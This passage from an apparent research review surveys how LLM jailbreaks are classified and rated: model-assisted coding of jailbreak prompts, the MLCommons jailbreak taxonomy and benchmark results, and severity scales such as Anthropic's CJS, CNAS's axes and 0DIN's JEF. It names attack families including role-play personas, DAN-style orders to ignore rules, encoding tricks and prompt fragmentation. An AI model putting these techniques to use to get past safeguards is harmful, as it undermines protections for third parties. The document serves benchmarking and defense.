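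The real audit also needs reweighting by category, because malware makes up more than half of the 125 requests but a much smaller share of the audit. Weighting each category by its number of requests, and leaving out "Other", lowers the experts' agreement with each other from 72.6% of prompts to about 60%. It raises the match between the models' vote and the experts' shared labels from 71.1% to about 82%. These estimates are rough because they still don't account for the number of votes or the repeated requests.

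### Models as coders of technique

Damianakis and Psounis provide better evidence on technique, using a single model and a detailed codebook. More than 99.5% of the quotations the model gave to support its labels appeared exactly in the text, though the model can quote accurately and still choose the wrong category. The codebook sets an order for the decisions, starting with decoding any hidden text, and gives rules for recurring borderline cases. For example, it classifies a claim of authority as social engineering if it appears in ordinary prose and as structural spoofing if it appears in a fake system tag.

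Only one of the two researchers labeled the 300 test records, and did so without seeing the model's labels or the records' sources. The table gives micro-averaged F1 for the comparison between the model's labels and the researcher's, and for a repeat run of the model on 64 records.

| Comparison | Six classes | 34 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Model and researcher | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Model and its own repeat run | 0.99 | 0.97 |

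The model's labels matched its own earlier labels more closely than they matched the researcher's, so its errors are partly systematic and repeated runs would not remove them. Labeling eight records at a time instead of one lowered its agreement with its earlier labels to 0.96 for classes and 0.94 for techniques.

A good codebook may not be enough for a model to apply labels that require specialist judgment. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested how well models labelled people's explanations of how they had looked for security flaws in code. With the simplest instructions, accuracy was 0.78 but kappa was only 0.37. Adding definitions of the codes produced the only significant improvement, while longer explanations and examples helped little. The study advises against using models as automatic coders for security-relevant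 material. Coding these comments, like coding jailbreak prompts, depends on understanding what the writer was trying to do.

Some researchers validate their labels only with other models. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) uses five models to decide whether each of 1,554 prompts asks for working malicious code or for security knowledge, and reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa. As a human benchmark, it cites an earlier study that compared models with people on conversational safety. That study used a different task, so it cannot show whether the five models make the same mistakes when separating requests for malicious code from requests for security knowledge.

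## The MLCommons taxonomy: one category per prompt

MLCommons gives each jailbreak attack a single technique label so that it can compare models and successive releases of its benchmark. The consortium publishes AILuminate, a safety test in which models respond to plain harmful requests. In October 2025 it added version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark, which disguises such requests with known techniques and measures how much worse the models do. MLCommons reported that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. But the attacks had only loose descriptive labels, so the results did not show clearly which kinds of manipulation a model could resist.

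The taxonomy followed in February 2026 as version 0.7. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) set out categories and rules but published no scores for models. Version 1.0 added scores in October 2026 and uses the same taxonomy.

### Why a single hierarchy

Maple and colleagues chose a single hierarchy over several independent dimensions because a hierarchy gives every attack exactly one position, which they consider necessary for a benchmark.

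A benchmark reports success rates by category, and these rates change if two coders put the same attack in different categories. If an attack can have several labels, one success raises the rates of several categories, and a few attacks can appear to cover most of the taxonomy.

Categories also help benchmark makers choose attacks. Informal collections contain too many famous role-play templates, and those who draw from every category are less likely to overlook effective but little-known methods.

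Single labels also make releases easier to compare. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 30% of role-play attacks and 10% of encoding attacks. On a release with equal numbers of each, its overall rate would be 20%. If the next release had three encoding attacks for every role-play attack, the rate would fall to 15%, even though the model had not changed. Readers could see this from the results by category, and because no attack belongs to two categories, they could reweight the second release to match the first.

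This is a good argument for single labels in a benchmark, but part of the benefit comes from fixed rules, which a multi-label scheme can also have. The hierarchy also applies only to technique. Each attacked prompt keeps the hazard label of the plain request it came from, so the benchmark still classifies it by both technique and hazard.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by target and technique to check which ones a group of benchmarks covers. Its grid of four targets and six techniques is based on a taxonomy with 507 leaves (lowest-level categories) from 932 security studies. The grid reveals gaps that a list of techniques would miss, such as a technique that benchmarks have tried on one target but not on another. It also covers attacks well beyond single-prompt jailbreaks.

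### Six requirements and a self-assessment

Maple and colleagues turned the needs of a benchmark into six requirements for a taxonomy.

| Requirement | Problem it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Cover only attacks that consist of one prompt to a finished model | Results mix weak safeguards with tampered training data or flaws in the surrounding system |
| Sort attacks first by how they work | Very different attacks share a label such as "policy evasion" |
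| Put each prompt in exactly one leaf | Double counting inflates coverage |
| Use one criterion for each split | A new attack fits several branches |
| Base every category on prompts that someone can run | Categories are too abstract to test |
| Cover the main kinds of attack | A benchmark tests mostly role-play and misses other weaknesses |

MLCommons criticizes how earlier schemes group attacks. Risk lists such as OWASP's sort attacks by potential harm, so an encoding trick and a role-play prompt can end up under the same heading. Schemes organized by system component or development stage put jailbreaks beside attacks on training data, which need quite different tests. Surveys of prompt attacks come closer to what a benchmark needs, but many mix criteria, so one prompt fits several branches.

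Maple and colleagues also scored eight earlier prompt-focused schemes against the six requirements. The Sapienza taxonomy met three, the most of any. The HackAPrompt hierarchy, Hong and colleagues' survey and one other scheme met two each, and the remaining four met one each. The MLCommons taxonomy was the only one to meet all six.

This result is weak evidence that the taxonomy is better, because the same people wrote the requirements, built the taxonomy and assigned the scores. Some of the requirements also describe what this benchmark needs rather than what makes a taxonomy good. The Sapienza researchers studied conversations and deliberately gave them several labels, so their scheme should fail at least two of the requirements.

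The MLCommons taxonomy's own score on coverage is questionable because the requirement lists translation among the major kinds of attack, but Maple and colleagues exclude multilingual and cross-lingual attacks from their scope. Both ten-pattern schemes for forum prompts had a category for translation.

### How the tree was built

The MLCommons taxonomy uses an eleven-stage construction method from information systems research. The method starts with one principle for defining every branch, which here is how an attacker changes a single prompt to make a deployed model break its safety rules. Branches cannot be defined by the attacker's goal, the potential harm or the part of the system involved.

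Maple and colleagues searched four research databases for work in English from 2015 to 2025, following a protocol for systematic reviews. They added online lists and code repositories because several important jailbreaks circulated among practitioners before researchers published anything about them. A separate rule lets them include attacks that suddenly become prominent, for example through press coverage or rapid uptake by people who test models.

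They drafted the main branches from existing taxonomies and their own knowledge, then tried to place every collected attack in one of them. If an attack fitted two branches or none, or if a branch had become a catch-all, they first tightened the definitions. They split or merged branches only if that failed, and they placed all the attacks again after each change.

They would stop only when no branch needed to be added, split or merged, every leaf had a real example, and every collected attack fitted exactly one leaf. The tree also had to stay small enough for practitioners to use. Each split has an "axis sentence" that states the deciding cue, and each leaf has a definition, an example, and cues for what to include and exclude.

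This process was more systematic than that behind any of the forum schemes. But Maple and colleagues classified reusable kinds of attack described in papers and repositories, not individual prompts. Published attacks usually come with an explanation of how they work, which forum prompts rarely have. Maple and colleagues also excluded sources that lacked enough detail for unambiguous placement. Their success in finding one leaf for every attack is therefore weak evidence that a coder could easily do the same with prompts from Reddit or Discord.

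The stopping rules also allow an exception for any branch deliberately designed for several labels, which is hard to reconcile with the third requirement.

### Four families and eight categories

The hierarchy has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The spelling or wording of the request, but not its meaning | Plain perturbations; transfer perturbations |
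| Encoding abuse | The way the text is encoded or formatted | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | The model's apparent rules or role, by openly telling it to adopt new ones | Direct override patterns; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | How the parts of the prompt fit together | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

The MLCommons taxonomy divides perturbation into four lowest-level categories, two plain and two transfer. Plain perturbations, which an attacker makes by hand for one prompt, are either small changes to characters or local rewording. Transfer perturbations, which are meant to work on many prompts and models, are either trigger phrases found by repeated testing or paraphrases that keep working when reused.

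The other 13 leaves fall under the remaining six categories. Encoding and Unicode tricks include encoded text and invisible characters. Wrappers and schemas put the request inside a rigid format, such as a data structure. Direct overrides order the model to ignore its instructions, and role-play prompts give it a persona. Content framing surrounds a harmful request with harmless context, and fragment assembly breaks a request into pieces or mixes safe and unsafe parts.

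Maple and colleagues say that a coder should be able to classify a prompt from its observable properties alone. The split between plain and transfer perturbations seems to break this rule, because it depends on how the attacker produced the text and whether they meant to reuse it. A person and an algorithm could write the same paraphrase. Forum prompts are especially hard to classify this way because people often write them by hand and share them for reuse.

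Some neighboring categories are also hard to tell apart. Replacing letters with similar-looking Unicode characters counts as perturbation, but inserting invisible Unicode characters counts as encoding abuse. Text added at the start or end of a prompt could be classified as a trigger phrase, which falls under perturbation, or as a way of steering the model by position, which Maple and colleagues list under encoding and formatting. A detailed axis sentence could settle these cases, but only if coders interpret it the same way.

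### Placing a persona with an encoded request

The invented example of the retired swindler combines a persona with an encoded request for a phishing message. The persona fits the category of role-play and templates, while the encoding fits the category of encoding and Unicode tricks. The coder has to choose the dominant mechanism, which Maple and colleagues describe as the main way the unsafe request gets past the model's safeguards.

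One could find the dominant mechanism by testing the parts separately. These invented success rates show what might happen with two models.

| Version of the prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% |
| Persona only | 5% | 40% |
| Encoding only | 40% | 5% |
| Persona and encoding | 45% | 45% |

For the same prompt, encoding is dominant on model A and the persona is dominant on model B. A label based on these tests could change whenever MLCommons tested a new model, which would defeat the purpose of stable categories. A label based only on the text would stay the same, but the coder would have to guess which part is dominant.

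A fixed priority, such as labeling any encoded prompt as encoding, would be easy to repeat, but it would distort the totals.

Now suppose the persona and the encoding each succeed 5% of the time alone and 45% of the time together. Neither is dominant, because the attack depends on the combination. Maple and colleagues leave such prompts out of the taxonomy and reserve them for future extensions.

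### What the rule leaves out of forum collections

Prompts that combine techniques are common in forum collections and chat logs. Many of them may still have a dominant mechanism, so the MLCommons rule might exclude only a minority of them. Which prompts it excludes would depend on the coder, since "clear dominance" has no numerical threshold.

The DAN prompts show how the rule might work in practice. They typically combine an unrestricted persona with orders to ignore the usual rules, and some ask for two responses, one with restrictions and one without. All of these devices belong to the overt carriers family, so coders would probably agree on the family. But they might disagree on the category, because the persona fits role-play and templates while the orders fit direct override patterns. The choice of category matters because the two had very different success rates in version 1.0.

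Maple and colleagues also exclude attacks spread over several messages (multi-turn attacks) and instructions hidden in documents that a model retrieves. Few forum templates depend on hidden documents, but chat logs and competitions contain many multi-turn attacks.

Leaving out mixed prompts makes it easier to link a result to one technique, but the benchmark may miss attacks that succeed because their parts reinforce one another. If people combine techniques because combinations work better, the benchmark would underestimate what a determined user can do.

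### Attacks that fit no leaf

Maple and colleagues have a procedure for an attack that does not fit the tree even after small changes to the definitions. They describe what is new about the attack and propose a branch or split. They then look for other attacks that use the same trick, add the branch provisionally, and reclassify the whole collection. They keep the branch only if it explains something the old tree could not and still describes how an attacker changes the prompt.

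Maple and colleagues give the example of an attack that exploits the limit on how much text a model can process, which they suggest might need a new top-level branch in the tree. This attack resembles Context Overflow, the padding technique from HackAPrompt.

Searching for other examples is a sensible way to avoid adding a category for every new attack. But an attack nobody has copied yet may then have no category, which could delay its inclusion in the benchmark.

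The procedure may conflict with the aim of keeping releases comparable. Maple and colleagues want existing branches to keep their meaning and new attacks to be added as new leaves, without moving old attacks. If some older attacks also belonged in a new branch, Maple and colleagues would have to either move them and change past results, or leave them where they no longer fit best. MLCommons plans to review the taxonomy periodically as new attacks appear.

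### No published figure for agreement on placement

Maple and colleagues require that independent annotators using the taxonomy give the same prompt the same classification, but this requirement is not evidence that annotators do so. Neither their description of how they placed the collected attacks nor the version 1.0 paper gives a figure for agreement between annotators on leaf, category or family.

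MLCommons names "non-deterministic labeling" as a problem with earlier evaluations. To show that its taxonomy solves this problem, the consortium could have outside coders label unfamiliar prompts using the written guide. The coders should be able to answer that no mechanism is dominant, because disagreement about which prompts to exclude matters as much as disagreement about how to classify the rest.

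Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough to expect at least five chance agreements per category. If the classes at each level are equally common, two coders would need about 80 prompts to test four families, 320 to test eight categories and 1,445 to test 17 leaves. Rare leaves would require still more, so a first study might reasonably stop at the eight categories, the level at which the benchmark reports its results.

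Only authorized reviewers can check how MLCommons classified the attacks in version 1.0, because it keeps the attacks' identities secret. Maple and colleagues want to avoid helping attackers and to prevent developers from training models to resist the test rather than jailbreaks in general. These are good reasons, but MLCommons could still test its coders on public prompts without revealing anything about the benchmark.

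### What version 1.0 measured

Maple and colleagues tested eight models whose weights are public. Three were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and five were larger, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They chose popular models by download count, taking at most one per developer in each size class. They lost two more models when the hosting service changed its catalog.

The 264 seed prompts, the plain harmful requests that the attacks disguise, came from a public set of about 12,000. Maple and colleagues ran that set on 12 systems and kept requests that at least two had answered unsafely. Among those, they preferred requests that most systems had handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 requests for each of 11 hazards, favoring short, direct ones that were easy to transform. The baseline rate of unsafe responses therefore applies to this selected set, not to harmful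 requests in general.

Maple and colleagues implemented 12 attacks but analyzed only 11, because the automated judge could not properly assess responses to the twelfth. That attack was the only one in the content framing category, so the category has no result.

| | Plain requests | Under attack | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
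| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The figures are shares of responses that the judge classified as unsafe, and MLCommons calls the change under attack the Resilience Gap. Models refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, but the unsafe rates for these hazards also increased the most. Under attack, the rates for all 11 hazards were between 14.78% and 22.66%, so the attacks removed much of the extra protection against requests on the most dangerous subjects.

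Some baseline figures come from very few unsafe responses. With 24 requests and eight models, each hazard has 192 baseline responses, so 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses and 3.65% for weapons is seven. Still, the increases are too large for a few extra unsafe responses at baseline to explain.

The increase also differed sharply between models. The three small ones had an average increase of about 21 percentage points. If the total weights all eight models equally, the average change for the five large ones must have been close to zero. Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked. They may have detected the disguise and refused, or failed to interpret the transformed request. The judge may also have misclassified unusual responses. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

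Although the two releases share a taxonomy, Maple and colleagues caution against comparing the overall increase with the 19.8 points in version 0.5, because the models, seed prompts, attacks and judges all changed.

### What the human and automated raters judged

The rater figures in version 1.0 concern the models' responses. They do not measure whether anyone can classify the attacks.

Human raters scored each response on two scales from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures how far a response treats harmful behavior as acceptable, and enablement measures how much it helps someone carry out that behavior. For most hazards, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

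Nine people independently rated the same 40 responses. Maple and colleagues report these reliability figures:

| Judgment | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 0.88 |
| Enablement | 0.63 |
| Legitimization | 0.54 |

The final verdict can be more reliable than the scores behind it, because a disagreement between 0 and 1 does not affect the verdict. Maple and colleagues do not name the statistic, so readers cannot tell whether 0.88 is corrected for chance. One reviewer labeled the other 819 of the 859 responses in the human-labeled set, and agreement on the first 40 cannot show how accurate that reviewer was.

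An ensemble of language models judged the benchmark's responses. It judged 16.4% of the responses that humans had labeled unsafe to be safe, and 37.9% of those that humans had labeled safe to be unsafe. Maple and colleagues consider these error rates too high, but say the judge was stable enough to rank models against a reference system.

The 37.9% false-positive rate cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge with that rate would flag 37.9% of responses even if all of them were safe, yet the benchmark reports only 18.65% unsafe responses under attack and 11.08% without an attack. The judge's false-positive rate must therefore have been lower on the benchmark than on the human-labeled set, possibly because the benchmark contains more plain refusals, which are easier to judge. This means readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

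The judge's error rate may also differ between attacks. A response in code or an unusual format is harder to judge than ordinary prose, so part of the gap between two attack categories could come from the judge's errors. Maple and colleagues held back scores in the February paper because they argued that a single accuracy figure hides weaknesses on particular kinds of attack. They wanted the next release to measure the judge's reliability for each attack family, but version 1.0 reports only the pooled error rates. The human-labeled set also contains no responses to two attacks added to the benchmark later.

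### One or two attacks for a whole category

Role-play and templates had the highest average rate of unsafe responses, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. The rates for direct overrides, encoding and Unicode tricks, and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they give the model a reason or a format for answering than when they only change how the request looks.

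The 11 analyzed attacks cover seven categories, so at least three categories had only one attack. If each attack was tested with all 264 requests on all eight models, it produced 2,112 responses, enough to estimate its success rate quite precisely. But one attack's success rate doesn't show how other attacks in its category would perform.

Testing two attacks per category is better than testing one, but it still gives a poor idea of how much attacks within a category vary. For example, a benchmark that used only prefix injection to represent the Sapienza taxonomy's goal-conflict family would have made the whole family look far more dangerous than it was.

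Maple and colleagues also tuned the MLCommons attacks by trying several versions of each on three models and keeping those with the highest success rates. This is reasonable for a stress test, but it makes the attacks less typical of their categories. One of the three models, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, was also among the eight in the benchmark, and a closely related version helped to generate prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the small Qwen model's measured weakness may be exaggerated.

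When a transformation failed, the benchmark replaced the prompt with one from a different attack in the same category. This treats attacks in a category as interchangeable, which the benchmark has not shown.

The rate for encoding and Unicode tricks may be low because some models failed to decode the requests, so it does not show that models are safe against these tricks. A more capable model with the same safety training might be easier to attack this way.

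The large gap between role-play and direct overrides is a reason to investigate role-play further, but only weak evidence that role-play attacks in general are more than twice as successful as direct overrides, especially since a DAN-style prompt could belong to either category.

Claims about coverage depend on how finely a taxonomy divides the attacks. With one leaf per attack, the 12 attacks in version 1.0 can cover at most 12 of the 17 leaves, or 71%. If each matched one leaf in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, they would cover at most 2.4% of its 507 leaves. That taxonomy has a wider scope, and 106 of its leaves come from reasoning about possible threats rather than data, so 2.4% would be an unfair score for a jailbreak benchmark. But 71% would be an equally misleading estimate of the share of real jailbreaks the benchmark represents.

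Maple and colleagues describe version 1.0 as covering the taxonomy's categories but not every leaf within them, and they plan to add attacks across the taxonomy in version 1.1. With several independently chosen attacks in each category, they could measure how much attack success varies within categories as well as between them.

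## Scoring reported jailbreaks on several axes of severity

A company cannot judge how urgent a jailbreak report is from its technique label. One role-play prompt might make a model swear, while another makes it write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The bug-bounty program described in 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* receives hundreds of submissions a month, so it needs to rank them. Severity scales rank reports by how much damage a jailbreak could do and how easily others could use it.

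A second reason for such scales, according to Anthropic, is that developers and governments have no agreed terms for describing how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026, this contributed to a dispute that took one of Anthropic's models offline.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, an analysis by the US think tank CNAS (2026), described the dispute while it was still going on. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks.

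Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. The US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the only support for it was "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". These statements do not really contradict each other, because Anthropic was describing how many tasks the jailbreak worked on and how well it was documented, while the administration was describing the source's credibility. Neither statement covers how much more an attacker could have done with the jailbreak than with existing tools, which matters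 more than breadth if the one task it unlocks is dangerous enough.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that by July 3 Anthropic had restored the model worldwide and published a draft severity scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Anthropic collaborated on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity initiative. Amazon's researchers had reportedly broken the model before Amazon helped with the scale.

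### Four axes and five levels

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale applies only to jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | Question for the scorer | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does one successful jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available? | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
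| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the same technique work? | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack? | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models, so a jailbreak could produce something that would impress a professional hacker but take a very skilled prompter to reproduce. Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain because the attacker may still need expert judgment to pick out the results that work.

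The scorer works through the axes as follows:

1. Score capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or "Informational".
2. Score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total to a provisional level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).
4. Decide whether the total understates the real risk. The scorer may raise the level but never lower it.

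Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak may move up a level if, for example, its output alone is dangerous enough to need a response, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or it combines with other unfixed jailbreaks to make the overall risk much worse.

The stop at zero makes more sense given that Fable 5's filters block some harmless and low-risk requests as a safety margin, including requests to find software flaws that other models can already find. A jailbreak may therefore unblock something Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Without the rule, such a jailbreak could still earn a high total by being public, easy to use and broad.

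Most crowd-sourced prompts would get the top score for discoverability, because a technique already posted on a forum is public. The axis would separate a forum jailbreak from one that a specialist team has kept secret, but it would hardly distinguish the prompts within a collection such as JailbreakHub. Many forum prompts would not get a level. Anthropic puts fraud without malware outside the scope of its cyber filters, so the invented prompt about the retired swindler would probably not be scored, even though its message could cost bank customers their savings.

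### Why the same behavior can get a different level

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, logging software built into a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding this flaw at different times.

In two versions of the example, the model finds the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. The jailbreak gives an attacker something otherwise unavailable, so it scores above zero for capability gain and the scorer goes on to the other axes. In the third version, the model does essentially the same thing today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

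The 2021 versions also show why a scorer might need to raise a level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which limits its total score. But Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that could justify a higher level, even if the technique is narrow.

A CJS level therefore describes a jailbreak on a particular date. This is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve, while discoverability rises if someone publishes the technique, so a jailbreak's severity could rise or fall over time. The ban on lowering a level must apply only within a single assessment, since a fresh assessment of the Log4Shell jailbreak would lower its level. Anyone publishing a CJS level should include the date and the tools used for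 comparison, or readers will not know why two scores differ.

### What happens when the axes are added up

The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A capability gain of 4 is worse than a gain of 2, but the definitions don't make it twice as bad. Adding the scores treats every step on every axis as equal.

This can change the ranking. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, and a scorer gives two invented jailbreaks the following scores.

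| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Jailbreak B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

B comes out as more severe. Suppose the designers had instead numbered the same five steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 to reflect the idea that severity rises exponentially. The order of the steps is unchanged, but A now totals 11 and B still totals 8. The verbal definitions do not determine which numbering is right.

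Adding the scores is reasonable if the risk from a jailbreak is the product of four factors and each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same amount. The total then measures risk on a logarithmic scale. If every point triples the risk, for example, a jailbreak with a total of 8 is three times as dangerous as one with 7. This fits Anthropic's description of its levels as "logarithmic in spirit". On this reading, zero gain needs its own rule because a factor of zero makes the whole product zero, but adding a score of zero doesn't change the total.

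The defense holds only if a point for discoverability multiplies risk by as much as a point for capability gain, and Anthropic offers no evidence that it does. The axes may also overlap. A technique that takes little skill to use is probably easier to find, so the score could count one underlying property twice.

Jailbreaks with very different risks can also have the same total. A secret technique that gives experts a powerful new attack on a single vulnerability, but takes great skill to use, might score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, while a mildly useful trick might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Both would get the same provisional level wherever Anthropic draws the boundaries. The first jailbreak's level can be raised, but the final level then depends on someone's discretion rather than the sum. Publishing all four scores beside the level would let readers tell the two kinds of jailbreak apart.

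A severity scheme can use a decision tree instead of adding up scores across axes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in three systems for software flaws. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, produces a score from 0 to 10. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw, and SSVC uses a decision tree to recommend how urgently to respond. A decision tree for jailbreaks could send any report of expert-level gain to an emergency team, regardless of the jailbreak's breadth.

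### Other ways to choose the axes

CNAS proposed a rival scheme for the US government a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared. Both schemes have four axes, but the axes differ slightly.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unblocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
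| How many people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations or autonomous tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Universality covers every kind of harm, so a jailbreak that helps with both hacking and biological weapons would rate higher than one limited to hacking. On the CJS scale, only the hacking would count. Depth ranges from single messages to longer conversations to long tasks a model carries out as an agent. Depth seems a useful addition, because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail halfway through an attack that takes hours.

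CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other models and assess it. Depending on the risk, the response would range from a patch to restrictions on who can use the model or, at the extreme, an end to public access. CNAS doesn't combine the axes into a single score. This avoids the problems of adding them up, but officials would have to decide how a deep, narrow jailbreak compares with a shallow, universal one.

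0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* presents the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which comes from a bug bounty and defines breadth differently. JEF scores a tactic on three core dimensions, including its "blast radius" (the number of models and vendors it affects) and its retargetability (how flexibly an attacker can turn it to other uses). Like CVSS, JEF is meant to give a repeatable score, and 0DIN uses it to triage submissions. 0DIN has since added seven scoring attributes for kinds of harm the framework had missed.

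JEF and CJS could rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders. For example, a tactic that works on ten models but produces only what a public scanner could find would have a large blast radius but a CJS level of zero. One that works only on the world's most capable hacking model would have a small blast radius but might be critical on the CJS scale. The scores differ partly because 0DIN deals with models from many vendors, whereas a developer mainly wants to know what a jailbreak has extracted from its own model.

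Counting affected models should be easier to repeat than judging how much an expert would gain, provided that everyone tests the same list of models. Without a shared list, a researcher with a larger testing budget will find more affected models. Even with one, ten models from two companies are not ten independent tests. Scorers also have to decide how often a tactic must work on a model before counting that model as affected.

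The latest proposal comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (November 2026) that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The clearest change is that the proposal comes from a body representing several competing developers. Its members already have a use for a common scale, because they signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

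*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS still suits many security flaws in AI products but that safety problems need an approach specific to each customer. A response that would embarrass a bank might not matter to a company that makes horror games. This argument works well for offensive or off-brand content, but it is weaker for jailbreaks that help people attack third parties, because the victims suffer the same damage whichever company supplied the model.

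### Would two scorers agree?

Anthropic published its draft without a figure for how closely independent scorers agree, and no such figure is known for JEF or the Forum's proposal. Anthropic's examples show how it would score certain jailbreaks, but not whether others would give them the same scores.

Capability gain is likely to be the hardest axis to score. In a February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds at which its members take extra precautions. Many of these thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, meaning extra help for an attacker. The Forum says developers have to judge for themselves what these words mean, and that this subjectivity may make companies hard to compare.

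The scales also consider attackers of different skill levels. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft's "high" threshold concerns one with low to medium skill. The top score for capability gain on the CJS scale requires expert-level output or a large benefit to experts. A jailbreak that turned thousands of novices into competent hackers might not get that top score, although the total damage could be enormous. The Forum lists this kind of cumulative uplift as an open question.

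Small disagreements build up when scores are added. Suppose two scorers agree on 80% of axis scores and differ by one point on the rest, with their differences independent and equally likely to go either way. They will give identical scores on all four axes for only 41% of jailbreaks (0.8⁴), and the same total for about 49%, because some differences cancel out. Grouping totals into levels hides many of the remaining differences, but a one-point difference can still change the level when a total is close to a boundary.

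The boundary between 0 and 1 for capability gain matters most. If one scorer thinks a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new and another thinks it helps slightly, the first must stop at CJS-0, while the second adds the other three scores and could end up several levels higher. A study of agreement should therefore report how often scorers differ on this decision.

The closest evidence on real scorers comes from CVSS, whose users answer set questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users. They scored some metrics inconsistently even for common types of flaw, including the top three on a well-known list of dangerous software weaknesses. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The sample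 was small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 78%, but even the lower figure is a majority.

Jailbreak scorers may well do worse than CVSS scorers, because CVSS has existed for two decades, comes with detailed guidance, and asks many questions that are more concrete than how much a jailbreak would help an expert. But the CJS scale has fewer questions and only five final levels, which leaves less room for disagreement. Most participants in the CVSS survey knew about its problems and still found it useful, so a jailbreak scale could also help a company sort its reports even if it is too imprecise to justify an export ban.

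Developers could run a fair and relatively inexpensive test by giving several outside experts the same set of jailbreaks, including some already fixed. They would also provide the written scale and a list of the tools available on a given date. The experts would score the jailbreaks separately, and the researchers would report weighted kappa for each axis and for the final level.

### Checking scores against what happens

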